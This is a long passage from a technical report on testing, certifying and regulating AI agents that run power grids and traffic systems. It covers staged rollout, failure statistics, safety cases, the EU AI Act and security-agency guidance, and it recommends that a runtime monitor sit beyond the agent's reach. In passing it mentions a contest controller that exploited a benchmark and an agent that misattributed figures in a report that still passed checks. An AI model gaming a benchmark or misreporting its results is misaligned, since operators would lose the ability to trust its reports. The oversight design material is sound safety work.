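The monitor should run on separate hardware, under an account that the agent can't use. It should be able to stop the agent without the agent's cooperation. Two people should have to approve any change to the monitor's limits, using a system that the agent can't access.

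The logs need similar protection. The attackers in Poland reset the firewalls to their factory settings, which erased much of the evidence. At the smaller heat-and-power plant, staff accidentally deleted more logs when they reset the controllers to restart the turbine. Copying every log entry to a separate server that allows additions but not deletions would have preserved the entries recorded before the resets.

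## Testing and certifying a learning controller

Before a network company lets an agent act, it needs evidence that the agent makes good decisions, as well as evidence that it is secure against attackers. No single test can show that the agent's decisions are good. A simulator can produce thousands of emergencies overnight, but it omits whatever its designers overlooked. Tests in a real control room include those missing details, but may run for years without a serious emergency. Companies can therefore test an agent in stages, each closer to the real grid.

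### From the simulator to the control room

The table uses invented numbers to show one way to bring an agent into service. The agent watches for congestion, carries out small redispatches by itself and escalates everything else to human operators.

| Stage | Entry criterion | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Engineers have written down the operating envelope and defined a failure | No dangerous action in 3,000 varied scenarios that the developers have never seen |
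| Replay of past events | The company has full records of past disturbances | The agent acts safely or escalates in time in every recorded emergency |
| Hardware in the loop | Developers have frozen the software version | The agent copes with late, missing and false readings, and the monitor blocks every planted bad command |
| Shadow running | A one-way link supplies live data, and the agent cannot send commands | One year, including a summer and a winter peak, without a dangerous proposal or a missed danger |
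| Advisory mode | Operators have trained with the agent | Operators catch at least 90 per cent of the errors planted in simulator sessions |
| Limited autonomy | The caps, monitor and fallback have worked on the real equipment | One year of redispatches of up to 20 MW, none of which made the grid less secure |
| Wider autonomy | The agent has passed the earlier stages for each new type of action | None. Monitoring continues, and a dangerous action sends the agent back at least one stage |

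A recording of a past event shows what followed from the operators' decisions. If the agent would have opened a different line, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and a simulator has to fill in what would have happened. Shadow running has the same limitation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this problem for self-driving cars. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Likewise, if an agent warns of an overload and operators redispatch in time, the warning may have been right or needless. Analysts can use data logged just before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, but the result depends on their model.

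The log also has to record the kind of each error, because a needless call wastes ten minutes of an operator's time but a missed danger can black out a city. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log only counts errors, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when using the count cautiously.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real computers, network links and relays to a simulated grid that runs in real time. It can reveal faults that come from the installation rather than the agent's design. In the 2026 L2RPN contest, for example, Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller that kept using the sensitivity factors for the grid's starting topology, although the same code updated them in the team's own runs.

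Researchers on self-driving cars have proposed tying the size of each stage to the evidence so far. In "confidence bootstrapping", which Salako and Muhammad summarise, each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead, so exposure stays small while evidence is thin. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept some uncertainty at launch if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback from the field quickly reduces it. On a grid, this reasoning works only while the caps keep early mistakes small, because a large mistake could cause a blackout.

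### What a run without failures proves

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can put the failure rate below 1 per cent. To show that an agent causes fewer than one blackout in ten years, the company needs about 30 years without one. A single blackout during the test would raise the requirement to 47 years. Even a good agent that caused one blackout every 50 years on average would have a 45 per cent chance of causing at least one during the 30-year test.

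Counting decisions instead of years does not help. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week, so a week without failures puts the failure rate below 0.15 per cent per decision, which still allows up to three failures a week. Running the agent on 30 grids for one year adds up to 30 grid-years, but the copies share the same software and perhaps the same heatwave, so they are not 30 independent trials.

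The best 2026 contest results look much worse than this standard. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller failed in 19 of 208 simulated weeks, or 9 per cent, with a margin of error from about 6 to 14 per cent. At that rate, a grid would have nearly five blackouts a year. But the organisers chose those weeks to be hard. The simulator scheduled about 16 attacks a week, one on each of three regions roughly every 32 hours, although the controller avoided most of them through the benchmark exploit. The controller also could not cut off some consumers to save the rest. In the team's own 764 test weeks, 7 of the 58 failures came from redispatch requests that the generators could not deliver, which a real control room might have handled differently.

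Therefore, neither figure is a real-world rate. The 9 per cent figure comes from one artificial grid under one pattern of attacks. The 30-year calculation gives the highest rate consistent with a clean record, and the true rate could be far lower. The calculation also holds only if the coming years resemble the tested ones.

Small samples can also make a controller look more reliable than it is, a risk that *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) identifies in raw success rates. A controller that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding in at least 19 of 20 test runs, which would give it a measured success rate of 95 per cent or more.

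Using the same test scenarios repeatedly adds to the problem, because a version can be chosen for doing well by chance. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on one set of 208 weeks to decide which parts to keep. In the final test, on a separate, hidden set, the controller completed 189 weeks, compared with 184 on the first set. Its success was therefore not specific to the first set, but its overall score fell from 72.9 to 64.4 for reasons the team has not found.

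### Sampling rare events more often

Simulators can cover rare events faster through importance sampling. The tester deliberately simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each resulting failure less weight:

failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (true probability ÷ sampling probability)

where the sum runs over the trials that failed.

Suppose two major lines fail within an hour on one day in 1,000. A tester simulates 1,000 days and includes such a double failure on 500 of them. The agent causes a blackout on 50 of those 500 days. Double failures are 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each blackout counts as 1/500, or 0.002, of a blackout. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one blackout in 10,000 days (about 27 years). With ordinary sampling, the tester would have needed about 500,000 simulated days to see 50 blackouts.

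The estimate is still imprecise for ordinary days. The other 500 days passed without a blackout, but that shows only that the blackout rate on such days is below 3 in 500, or about two a year. The tester still has to simulate a great many ordinary days, though this takes little computing.

The figure of one day in 1,000 is a bigger weakness. If storms often bring down neighbouring lines together, and double failures happen on one day in 200 instead, the agent would cause a blackout every five or six years. The simulation results would be the same either way. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes large savings from such methods, but only when the sampling suits the problem. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (2026) applies one of them to overloads that follow a line fault. Its program learns which faults are most likely to overload other lines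 and samples those more often. It samples only faults on a fixed list of lines, so its results are probabilities given that one of those lines has failed, and they leave out any danger outside the list, however common.

### The AgentiGrid tests

Language-model agents need to be tested on whole tasks as well as single answers. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) describes a July test of AgentiGrid, an agent that runs power-flow software for planning studies. The test was planned as 480 runs, with ten attempts at each combination of two language models, six tasks and four grid sizes from 100 to 100,000 buses.

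The tasks differed in how many operations the agent had to chain together. At level 1, it had to find every bus that could supply a new 100 MW consumer. At level 3, it had to add a consumer and test the loss of each nearby component. Level 6 involved the loss of components in pairs and a remedy for each problem. The team also gave the grids realistic limits, because some earlier studies had used test grids whose lines and generators had practically unlimited capacity, which made almost any answer feasible.

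The agent solved only levels 1 and 2, and only on the grids of 100 and 1,000 buses. It succeeded in all 40 of those runs with GPT-5.4 and in 30 of 40 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the other ten, it left out the reactive part of the new demand, noticed the mistake and tried again, but the surrounding software treated the corrected request as a repeat and returned the old results. On the larger grids, slow code and an overlong description of the network stopped the agent from returning anything. At level 3, it never sent any outages to the solver.

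Ordinary software, rather than the language models, caused much of this. Other agents had done single studies on a 9,241-bus grid with over 99 per cent success, so the July result reflects one program rather than a limit of the technology. Four months later, Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026) reported in *AgentiGrid* on a revised version of the program. It simulated short circuits on a 10,000-bus grid in 120 sessions with four language models, and matched a human engineer's results every time.

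By the rule above, 120 successes put the failure rate below 2.5 per cent. However, the sessions repeated three fixed experiments, and the prompts named the buses and the fault, so the results show that the agent is consistent on those tasks, not that it can handle new ones. In two reports, the agent also wrongly attributed one bus's voltage to another, so it gave the drop caused by the new consumer as 0.026 of the normal voltage instead of 0.159. A check that traced every number to the solver's output would have passed both reports, because each number was correct on its own.

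### An exam for air-traffic agents

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, gave software agents a version of the exam that trainee controllers take. NATS, Britain's main air-traffic control company, teaches its trainees a five-month basic course built on the regulator's requirements. The team recreated the course's simulator exercises digitally, using about 30 for practice and keeping three 30-minute exercises hidden for the exam. An instructor watched each exam and wrote a report, and a certified assessor decided whether the agent was satisfactory in each skill. The exam left out radio communication and human factors such as resilience after mistakes.

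Hawk, one of the two agents, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths with an optimisation program.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
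| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Trainees need a satisfactory grade in every skill, so both agents failed. Yet the assessor's comments mention no case of either agent letting aircraft get too close. Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more, and the agents often failed to do this. The assessor noted six such lapses and one unsafe instruction by Hawk. An automatic score that counted only near misses would not have reflected these problems. Grid operators follow a principle similar to the one trainees learn, called the N-1 rule.

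To check whether the grades were reliable, the team had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they agreed about as well on the agents' runs as on the trainees'. The digital copy reproduced the flight paths of at least 92 per cent of aircraft within tolerances that instructors had suggested.

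These results are limited evidence about learning controllers because neither agent was a learned one. The August exam also apparently used the same three exercises as the January one, after Hawk's developers had read detailed comments on its mistakes, so some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. Ninety minutes of simulated traffic is also too short to measure how often rare failures occur, though it can expose poor technique.

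Grid companies could copy much of this. They have training simulators and experienced instructors, and PNNL has already written an operations manual for the 118-bus test grid, but they lack a shared practical exam. NERC certifies North American grid operators through a multiple-choice test, which would be of little use for assessing an agent. In a practical exam, assessors could grade whether the agent leaves the grid N-1 secure, calls an operator with time to spare and explains its choice in usable terms. The exam would need many more exercises than one for people, because an assessor can assume that a trainee who handles one overload well will recognise a slightly different one, but cannot assume the same of software.

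### Safety integrity levels

Makers of industrial safety equipment usually certify it under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how rarely they may fail dangerously. The failure-rate bands below apply to functions that run continuously or are needed more than once a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
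|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For functions needed at most once a year, the bands are ranges for the chance that a function fails when needed. That chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at SIL 4.

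Testing alone would take 34 failure-free years to demonstrate even the least strict failure rate allowed under SIL 1. For hardware, engineers calculate the failure rate from the known rates of its components. Software fails when an input exposes a design mistake, not because it wears out, so the standard asks for strict development methods, such as written requirements that reviewers can trace through the design to the code and its tests.

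A neural network fits this scheme poorly. Its code may be a few hundred lines of arithmetic that any reviewer can check, but its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set in training. No reviewer can trace a requirement such as "never overload the Northgate line" to particular numbers, and tests that run every line of code test the arithmetic, not what the network has learned.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three ways to combine AI with safety functions. Engineers can use AI inside the safety function, use conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help design safety functions. For a grid agent, protecting the equipment with a conventional function is by far the easiest to certify. The runtime monitor and relays then need a safety integrity level, but the agent does not.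 This works only for dangers the monitor can detect, and it may not detect a poor choice of topology.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information for engineers but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC, the international bodies that published it, are preparing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The part with the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

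UL 4600, an American standard written for self-driving vehicles, asks the developer for a safety case rather than setting a failure rate. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims. A network company could use that structure but would need its own list of hazards. None of these documents replaces the conformity assessment that EU law may require.

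### How North America reviews automatic schemes

Grids already have a review process for automation that acts on a wide area. A remedial action scheme detects predetermined conditions and responds automatically, for example by shutting down a power plant when the line that carries its output fails. NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), sets out how companies must get such schemes approved.

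The owner first sends the design to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator has four months to review it and looks for harmful interactions with other schemes and protection systems. NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer partly because it is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service.

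Under the review, the grid must stay stable, without cascades, overloads or unacceptable voltages, if any single component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake. The grid must also still perform as required if a single component fails when the scheme is needed. The coordinator can exempt a "limited impact" scheme from both tests if neither a mistaken action nor a failure to act could contribute to a cascade or instability.

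After approval, planners re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. The owner has 120 days to analyse each time the scheme acted or should have acted, and must test it every six years, or every twelve if its impact is limited. PRC-012-2 took effect in January 2021, and Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, still listed it in August 2026. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) includes no project to revise it, although it lists AI tools among the main topics for the next three years.

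An agent that chooses among hundreds of actions does not fit the definition well, because nobody has predetermined each condition and response. But most of the process would still apply. An independent body would review the agent, assess what would happen if it did the wrong thing at the worst moment, and examine what it did in every real disturbance.

The rule on changes would be harder to apply. Any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting an error needs a new review, while moving a trigger from 500 to 450 MW does not. Retraining can change an agent's response to every situation, so it would presumably count as a change of logic, and an agent retrained each month would always be awaiting review. A coordinator could instead review the caps and the monitor. If even the worst action they allow could not contribute to a cascade, the agent might qualify as limited impact regardless of how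 it was trained.

### A safety case for one agent

The redispatch agent from the start of this section serves as an example here, with invented evidence. The main claim of its safety case is that letting the agent shift up to 20 MW every five minutes, and up to 60 MW an hour, makes a blackout no more likely than if operators did the same work. Five smaller claims support this one.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
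|---|---|---|
| A wrong redispatch within the caps cannot start a cascade | Simulations of the worst permitted sequence from every five-minute state of the past year | A grid state that has not occurred before |
| The monitor blocks larger commands | Planted bad commands on the real equipment | A mistake in the monitor's limits |
| The agent stops and calls an operator when data is missing or conditions leave the envelope | Hardware tests with missing readings and extreme temperatures | False readings that agree with each other |
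| Operators answer in time and catch most errors | Simulator sessions set on busy evenings | Several urgent calls at once |
| Within the envelope, the agent recognises dangers it cannot handle and calls an operator | No misses in 12 real cases during shadow running, or in 300 simulated ones | Too few real cases, and a simulator that shares the agent's grid model |

The last claim is the weakest. An agent that misses more than one danger in five could still succeed in all twelve cases. The 300 simulated cases lower the upper bound on the miss rate to 1 per cent, but only for dangers that the simulator contains. If the agent searches for danger with the same grid model as the simulator, it will miss dangers that depend on anything the model leaves out, such as the cross-border line missing from Montenegro's model in June 2024, and the test will count its failure to warn as correct.

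Running another 3,000 simulations would not fix this. The company could test the agent against a model that a neighbouring company built independently, which would at least reveal differences near the border. It could also make the main claim depend less on the agent's calls by keeping the existing N-1 alarms and still requiring operators to follow them. If the agent missed a call, operators would then have the same warnings they have today. Under those conditions, the case supports small redispatches without approval, but it would no longer hold if the company cut the evening shift because the agent had been reliable.

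### Retraining and vendor updates

A safety case applies to one version of an agent on one version of the grid. How much of it the company has to redo after a change depends on what the change could affect.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining the agent | Simulation to shadow running, with new hidden scenarios |
| A new version of a vendor's language model | The same, plus checks of written reports and resistance to hidden instructions |
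| A new line or power plant on the grid | Simulation with the new grid model, including the worst action the caps allow |
| A higher cap or a new type of action | Every stage, for the added authority |
| A security patch | Replay to confirm that decisions are identical, and hardware in the loop |
| Many more copies of the agent | Tests of the whole fleet |

A short comparison between the old and new versions is not enough. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a contest controller that automatically compared two settings on ten scenarios and switched only if the improvement was statistically significant. In the validation phase, the new setting scored 16.5 points higher, so the controller adopted it. But over the full 208 weeks, the score rose by less than one point, which could be due to chance. In the final phase, the same new setting scored 4.2 points lower on ten scenarios, and the controller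 kept the old one.

Years of safe operation with an old version provide some evidence that a new version is safe, but less than a company might hope. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered 69 million miles without a fatality. Even if assessors are 80 per cent confident that the next version is at least as safe, it may need to drive another 69 million miles to support a claim that it is 100 times safer than human drivers, because the remaining 20 per cent of doubt outweighs most of the earlier evidence.

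*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates a similar discount for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because the doubt about summer remains. The paper assumes unchanged software and leaves updates to future work. Evidence gathered before a grid agent was retrained should probably be discounted more, since there is less reason to be sure that the retrained agent is no worse.

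A program can replay a year of records, run both versions of the controller on all 105,120 five-minute steps, and list the steps where their decisions differ, so that engineers can study those first. Engineers still need to test both versions in new emergencies, because their decisions may differ only in unusual conditions such as a storm.

A language model that runs on a vendor's servers can change without the company's knowledge. The contract should fix the version and require the vendor to give notice of any change and keep the old version available until the new one has finished shadow running. An agent that learns while it operates can change this way every day, so developers should turn off its learning while it is in service and train its successor separately.

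## What regulators and security agencies require

A safety case helps a company decide whether to trust an agent. What the company must prove to others depends on where the agent runs and, in the European Union, on its maker's stated purpose for it. The EU has set detailed requirements for some of these agents, but they do not apply yet. North America and Britain rely mostly on older rules that cover any control-room tool.

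### When EU law treats an agent as high-risk

Most of the duties in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a "narrow gateway" into this class for infrastructure systems, with three conditions. The system must be intended as a safety component. It must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Its user must be a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has designated under a separate EU directive. Whether an agent is high-risk can therefore depend on whether the network company using it has been designated.

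The Act also applies only to software that counts as AI, meaning systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Relays and automatic generation control (AGC) are therefore excluded, as is, probably, a plain max-pressure controller, but a neural network that controls the same traffic lights is covered. It is less clear how a court would treat a fixed formula written by a language model, like SignalClaw's.

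The meaning of "safety component" in the AI Act changed in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a component fulfils a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The developer sets that purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes systems meant solely to optimise performance, make a service more efficient or automate it. A vendor that advertises its agent as a way to prevent blackouts would struggle to claim this exclusion.

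The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (19 May 2026) add that the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It can do this by detecting dangerous conditions or urgent maintenance needs, preventing or limiting damage, or supervising another safety system. Assessors should also consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm anyway.

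### Where grid and signal agents fall

The draft guidelines contain worked examples that are the closest match to the agents in grids and traffic centres. The Commission's help service for companies repeats these examples on its page *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Example | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It controls or limits possible harm to road users |
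| Traffic analysis that triggers no changes by itself | No | Traffic systems can work without it |
| Demand forecasts used to optimise a grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance, supervised by a person | No | There is no direct link between an error and harm |
| Warnings of likely outages, sent to a control centre | No | Operators choose the response, and a false warning causes no outage |
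| Detection of unusual data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | None given |

Signal control is therefore high-risk if the controller counts as AI and the road authority is a critical entity. Google's Green Light leaves every change to city engineers, so it resembles the second example and would probably not be high-risk.

None of the examples covers an agent that dispatches power plants or switches lines itself. Swissgrid's Autopilot operates outside the EU, but a similar agent in an EU country would probably not be high-risk, because its stated purpose would be efficient service. It would choose the cheapest balancing energy, with automatic reserves and load shedding as backup. An agent that relieves overloads is harder to classify. An overheated line can sag into a tree and start a fire, and preventing that is a safety function. But protection relays would usually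 disconnect the line first, and the developer may describe the agent as a way to reduce congestion costs. A reasonable reading is that the agent is high-risk if the company depends on it to keep lines within their limits, but not if it only looks for cheaper ways to do what another system already ensures.

The European Commission's examples are not fully consistent. The table's example of unusual grid data closely resembles one on the list of exclusions, in which software detects unusual data and a human operator checks it. Both systems support decisions that people make, and the Commission does not explain why it treats them differently. It also warns that a faulty signal system could send two streams of traffic into each other, although conflict monitors exist to prevent this. If an independent backup counts in favour of a grid agent, it should also count in favour of a traffic agent.

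The reasoning about outage warnings covers only false alarms. A false warning does not cause an outage, but a missing warning can contribute to one, as happened in 2003 when FirstEnergy's alarms failed to sound. The exclusion is reasonable only while the company keeps its existing alarms and N-1 checks, so that operators do not start to depend on the new software.

### Draft guidelines and a later deadline

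The guidelines are still a draft, which was open for comments until 23 July, according to the European Commission's page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Secure Privacy (2026), a seller of compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them should write down its reasons.

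The amending law moved the start of the duties for high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the national governments, followed on 29 June. The regulation, dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

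Systems already in use on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald explains. An agent that entered service in November 2027 could run for years outside the Act, while an identical agent that started in January 2028 would have to comply. This gives companies a reason to deploy early and then put off improvements. Older systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. That deadline will apply to many traffic-signal agents, since cities usually run their own traffic lights.

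### Who has to do what

The Act divides the main duties between the "provider", who develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and the "deployer", who uses it.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, and test the agent against measures set in advance | Follow the instructions and monitor the agent in use |
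| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Accuracy and robustness | State how accurate the agent is, and protect it against faults and attacks | Supply suitable input data, as far as the deployer controls them |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the national authority | Tell the provider and the authority |

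A network company that buys an agent is normally the deployer. If it builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system. Retraining does not necessarily count as such a modification, because the Act excludes changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment. A provider could therefore include monthly retraining in that assessment, but this would not show that each retrained version is safe.

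For infrastructure systems, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside inspector. It declares that the system meets the requirements and keeps the technical documents for the authorities. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's rule on human oversight does not require an operator to approve each action, so an agent may act autonomously. People must be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop it in a safe state. On a grid, the stop button therefore has to start a fallback. The Act mentions automation bias but sets no minimum for how many of an agent's errors operators must catch, so a company could comply on paper even if its operators approve everything.

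Providers must report most serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, and those that disrupted critical infrastructure within two days. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, notes that this duty also starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Most blackouts end within a day, so it is unclear whether they count as irreversible. If an agent's fault led to a blackout and someone died because their ventilator stopped, the incident would count anyway. A near miss that operators corrected would usually not count, although other companies could learn a lot from it.

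### The December 2025 guidance from nine security agencies

Security agencies from seven countries offer more practical advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. The US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate led the work, with partners from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The voluntary guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

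The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For software that changes control settings directly, they suggest points at which a person can intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the system's state. Swissgrid's Autopilot, which activates balancing energy without approval, would fit this advice only if it had such points. The agencies do not give a time limit for human intervention. A grid operator cannot intervene in a process that lasts seconds, so the advice suits redispatch and switching better than frequency control.

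They are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. CAISO's outage-review agents are compatible with this advice because human reviewers make the final decisions, but an agent that approved outages based on its own written reasoning would conflict with it.

Companies should also set thresholds at which they return to a system without AI, though the agencies leave the numbers to each company. For the redispatch agent in the earlier safety case, an invented but reasonable set of thresholds might start the fallback and notify an operator if any one of three things happened: a key measurement was more than a minute old, forecast ranges meant to cover 98 per cent of outcomes had covered fewer than 90 per cent in the past month, or the runtime monitor had blocked three commands within an hour. The company's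 emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and staff can practise these steps in the simulator.

The logs should record AI decisions under an identity that differs from those of users and ordinary machines. This makes it possible to tell later whether an agent or a person opened a line. CISA and its partners also want companies to compare how often the AI gives false alarms with how often real problems occur. When real problems are rare, even an accurate predictor, like the one Lehna and colleagues trained, sends far more false warnings than correct ones.

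The agencies also recommend that companies use their supplier contracts to require details of any AI built into equipment, notice when the supplier learns that the AI can give bad advice, and the ability to turn the AI off. Without these terms, a network company might receive an AI agent as part of a routine equipment upgrade and never test it as an AI agent.

In their guidance, the agencies acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that current AI standards mostly concern office computing. They consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. A company that follows all the advice will have a better protected agent, but still no accepted certificate to show a regulator.

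### Older rules in North America and Britain

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024. It discussed uses and risks but imposed no requirements, and the agents of 2026 can do far more than the tools it covered. NERC's draft work plan for 2027 to 2029 lists AI tools among its main topics. FERC's July 2026 order on computational loads concerns data centres as consumers of electricity, not AI in control rooms. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary.

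NERC's existing standards are binding whatever software a company uses. PER-003 requires certified operators in the control-room positions that handle reliability. An agent cannot hold that certificate, so a company cannot leave a control room to software alone. The standard does not require an operator to approve every action, and automatic generation control has acted without approval for decades.

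Under TOP-001, transmission operators must ensure that a person or a program assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. TOP-010 requires a separate monitor that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails, a warning that FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. If an agent took over the alarms, it would presumably need such a monitor too. Security standards require companies to authorise and document changes to the software of their more important control systems. A newly trained model would probably count as a change, although NERC wrote these rules with ordinary programs in mind.

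These standards mostly cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. State utility commissions oversee the local networks where agents would manage home batteries and car chargers, so the requirements for these networks can vary by state. For American traffic signals, the national *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* forbids a signal controller to vary the length of the yellow light from cycle to cycle within one timing plan. Traffic engineers already keep this kind of setting out of agents' control, and the rule applies whether the controller uses a neural network or a fixed timetable.

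In May 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. Ofgem asks companies to aim for safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability, and to match their precautions to the risk. The guidance adds no new licence conditions, but existing legal duties still apply, so a company cannot excuse a breach by showing that an agent made the decision.

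| Rules | Binding? | What they apply to | Human role | Evidence | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | AI safety components used by critical entities | Able to override and stop the agent | Provider's own assessment, technical documents and logs | Two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, usually 15 for other cases |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | No | Any AI in operational technology | In the loop for critical actions | Tests away from live equipment, then continued checks | Voluntary |
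| NERC standards | Yes | Operation of the main North American grid with any tool | Certified operators in the control room | Records that auditors can check | Listed disturbances, usually within a day, and some cyber incidents within an hour |
| Ofgem guidance | No | AI in the British energy sector | Oversight in proportion to the risk | In proportion to the risk | Under existing rules |

None of these regimes sets a failure rate that an agent must stay below before it may act alone, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

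### Whether the EU rules are too narrow or too heavy

One criticism of the EU's approach is that it classifies an agent by its purpose rather than by the damage it could do. The European Commission classes a real-time translation tool for transport staff as high-risk but not imbalance-forecasting software, although it accepts that a wrong forecast could mislead traders and affect grid stability.

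The condition about critical entities leaves another gap, because the draft covers companies that pool home batteries or flexible demand only if a government has designated them as critical. Suppose 60 such companies each control 50 MW with the same vendor's agent. Each company may not seem critical on its own, and could then truthfully say that its agent is not high-risk. But a faulty update could remove 3,000 MW at once, as much as the whole continental grid's reserves could cover in the German solar case.

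Defenders of the narrow reading reply that the Act should concentrate on direct dangers. William Fry, another law firm, reports that the Commission has resisted pressure for a wider interpretation and wants classification to be proportionate, targeted and based on safety. If every demand forecast counted as high-risk, companies would spend time documenting software whose errors the reserves already cover. Other laws also still apply, such as the EU's grid regulation, which requires N-1 security whether a person or an agent chooses the redispatch. These arguments work well for forecasts and large network companies, but less well for fleets of small devices, where the danger comes from their combined response. Connection rules could address much of that danger by limiting how fast any pooled fleet may change its output, whether or not it uses AI.

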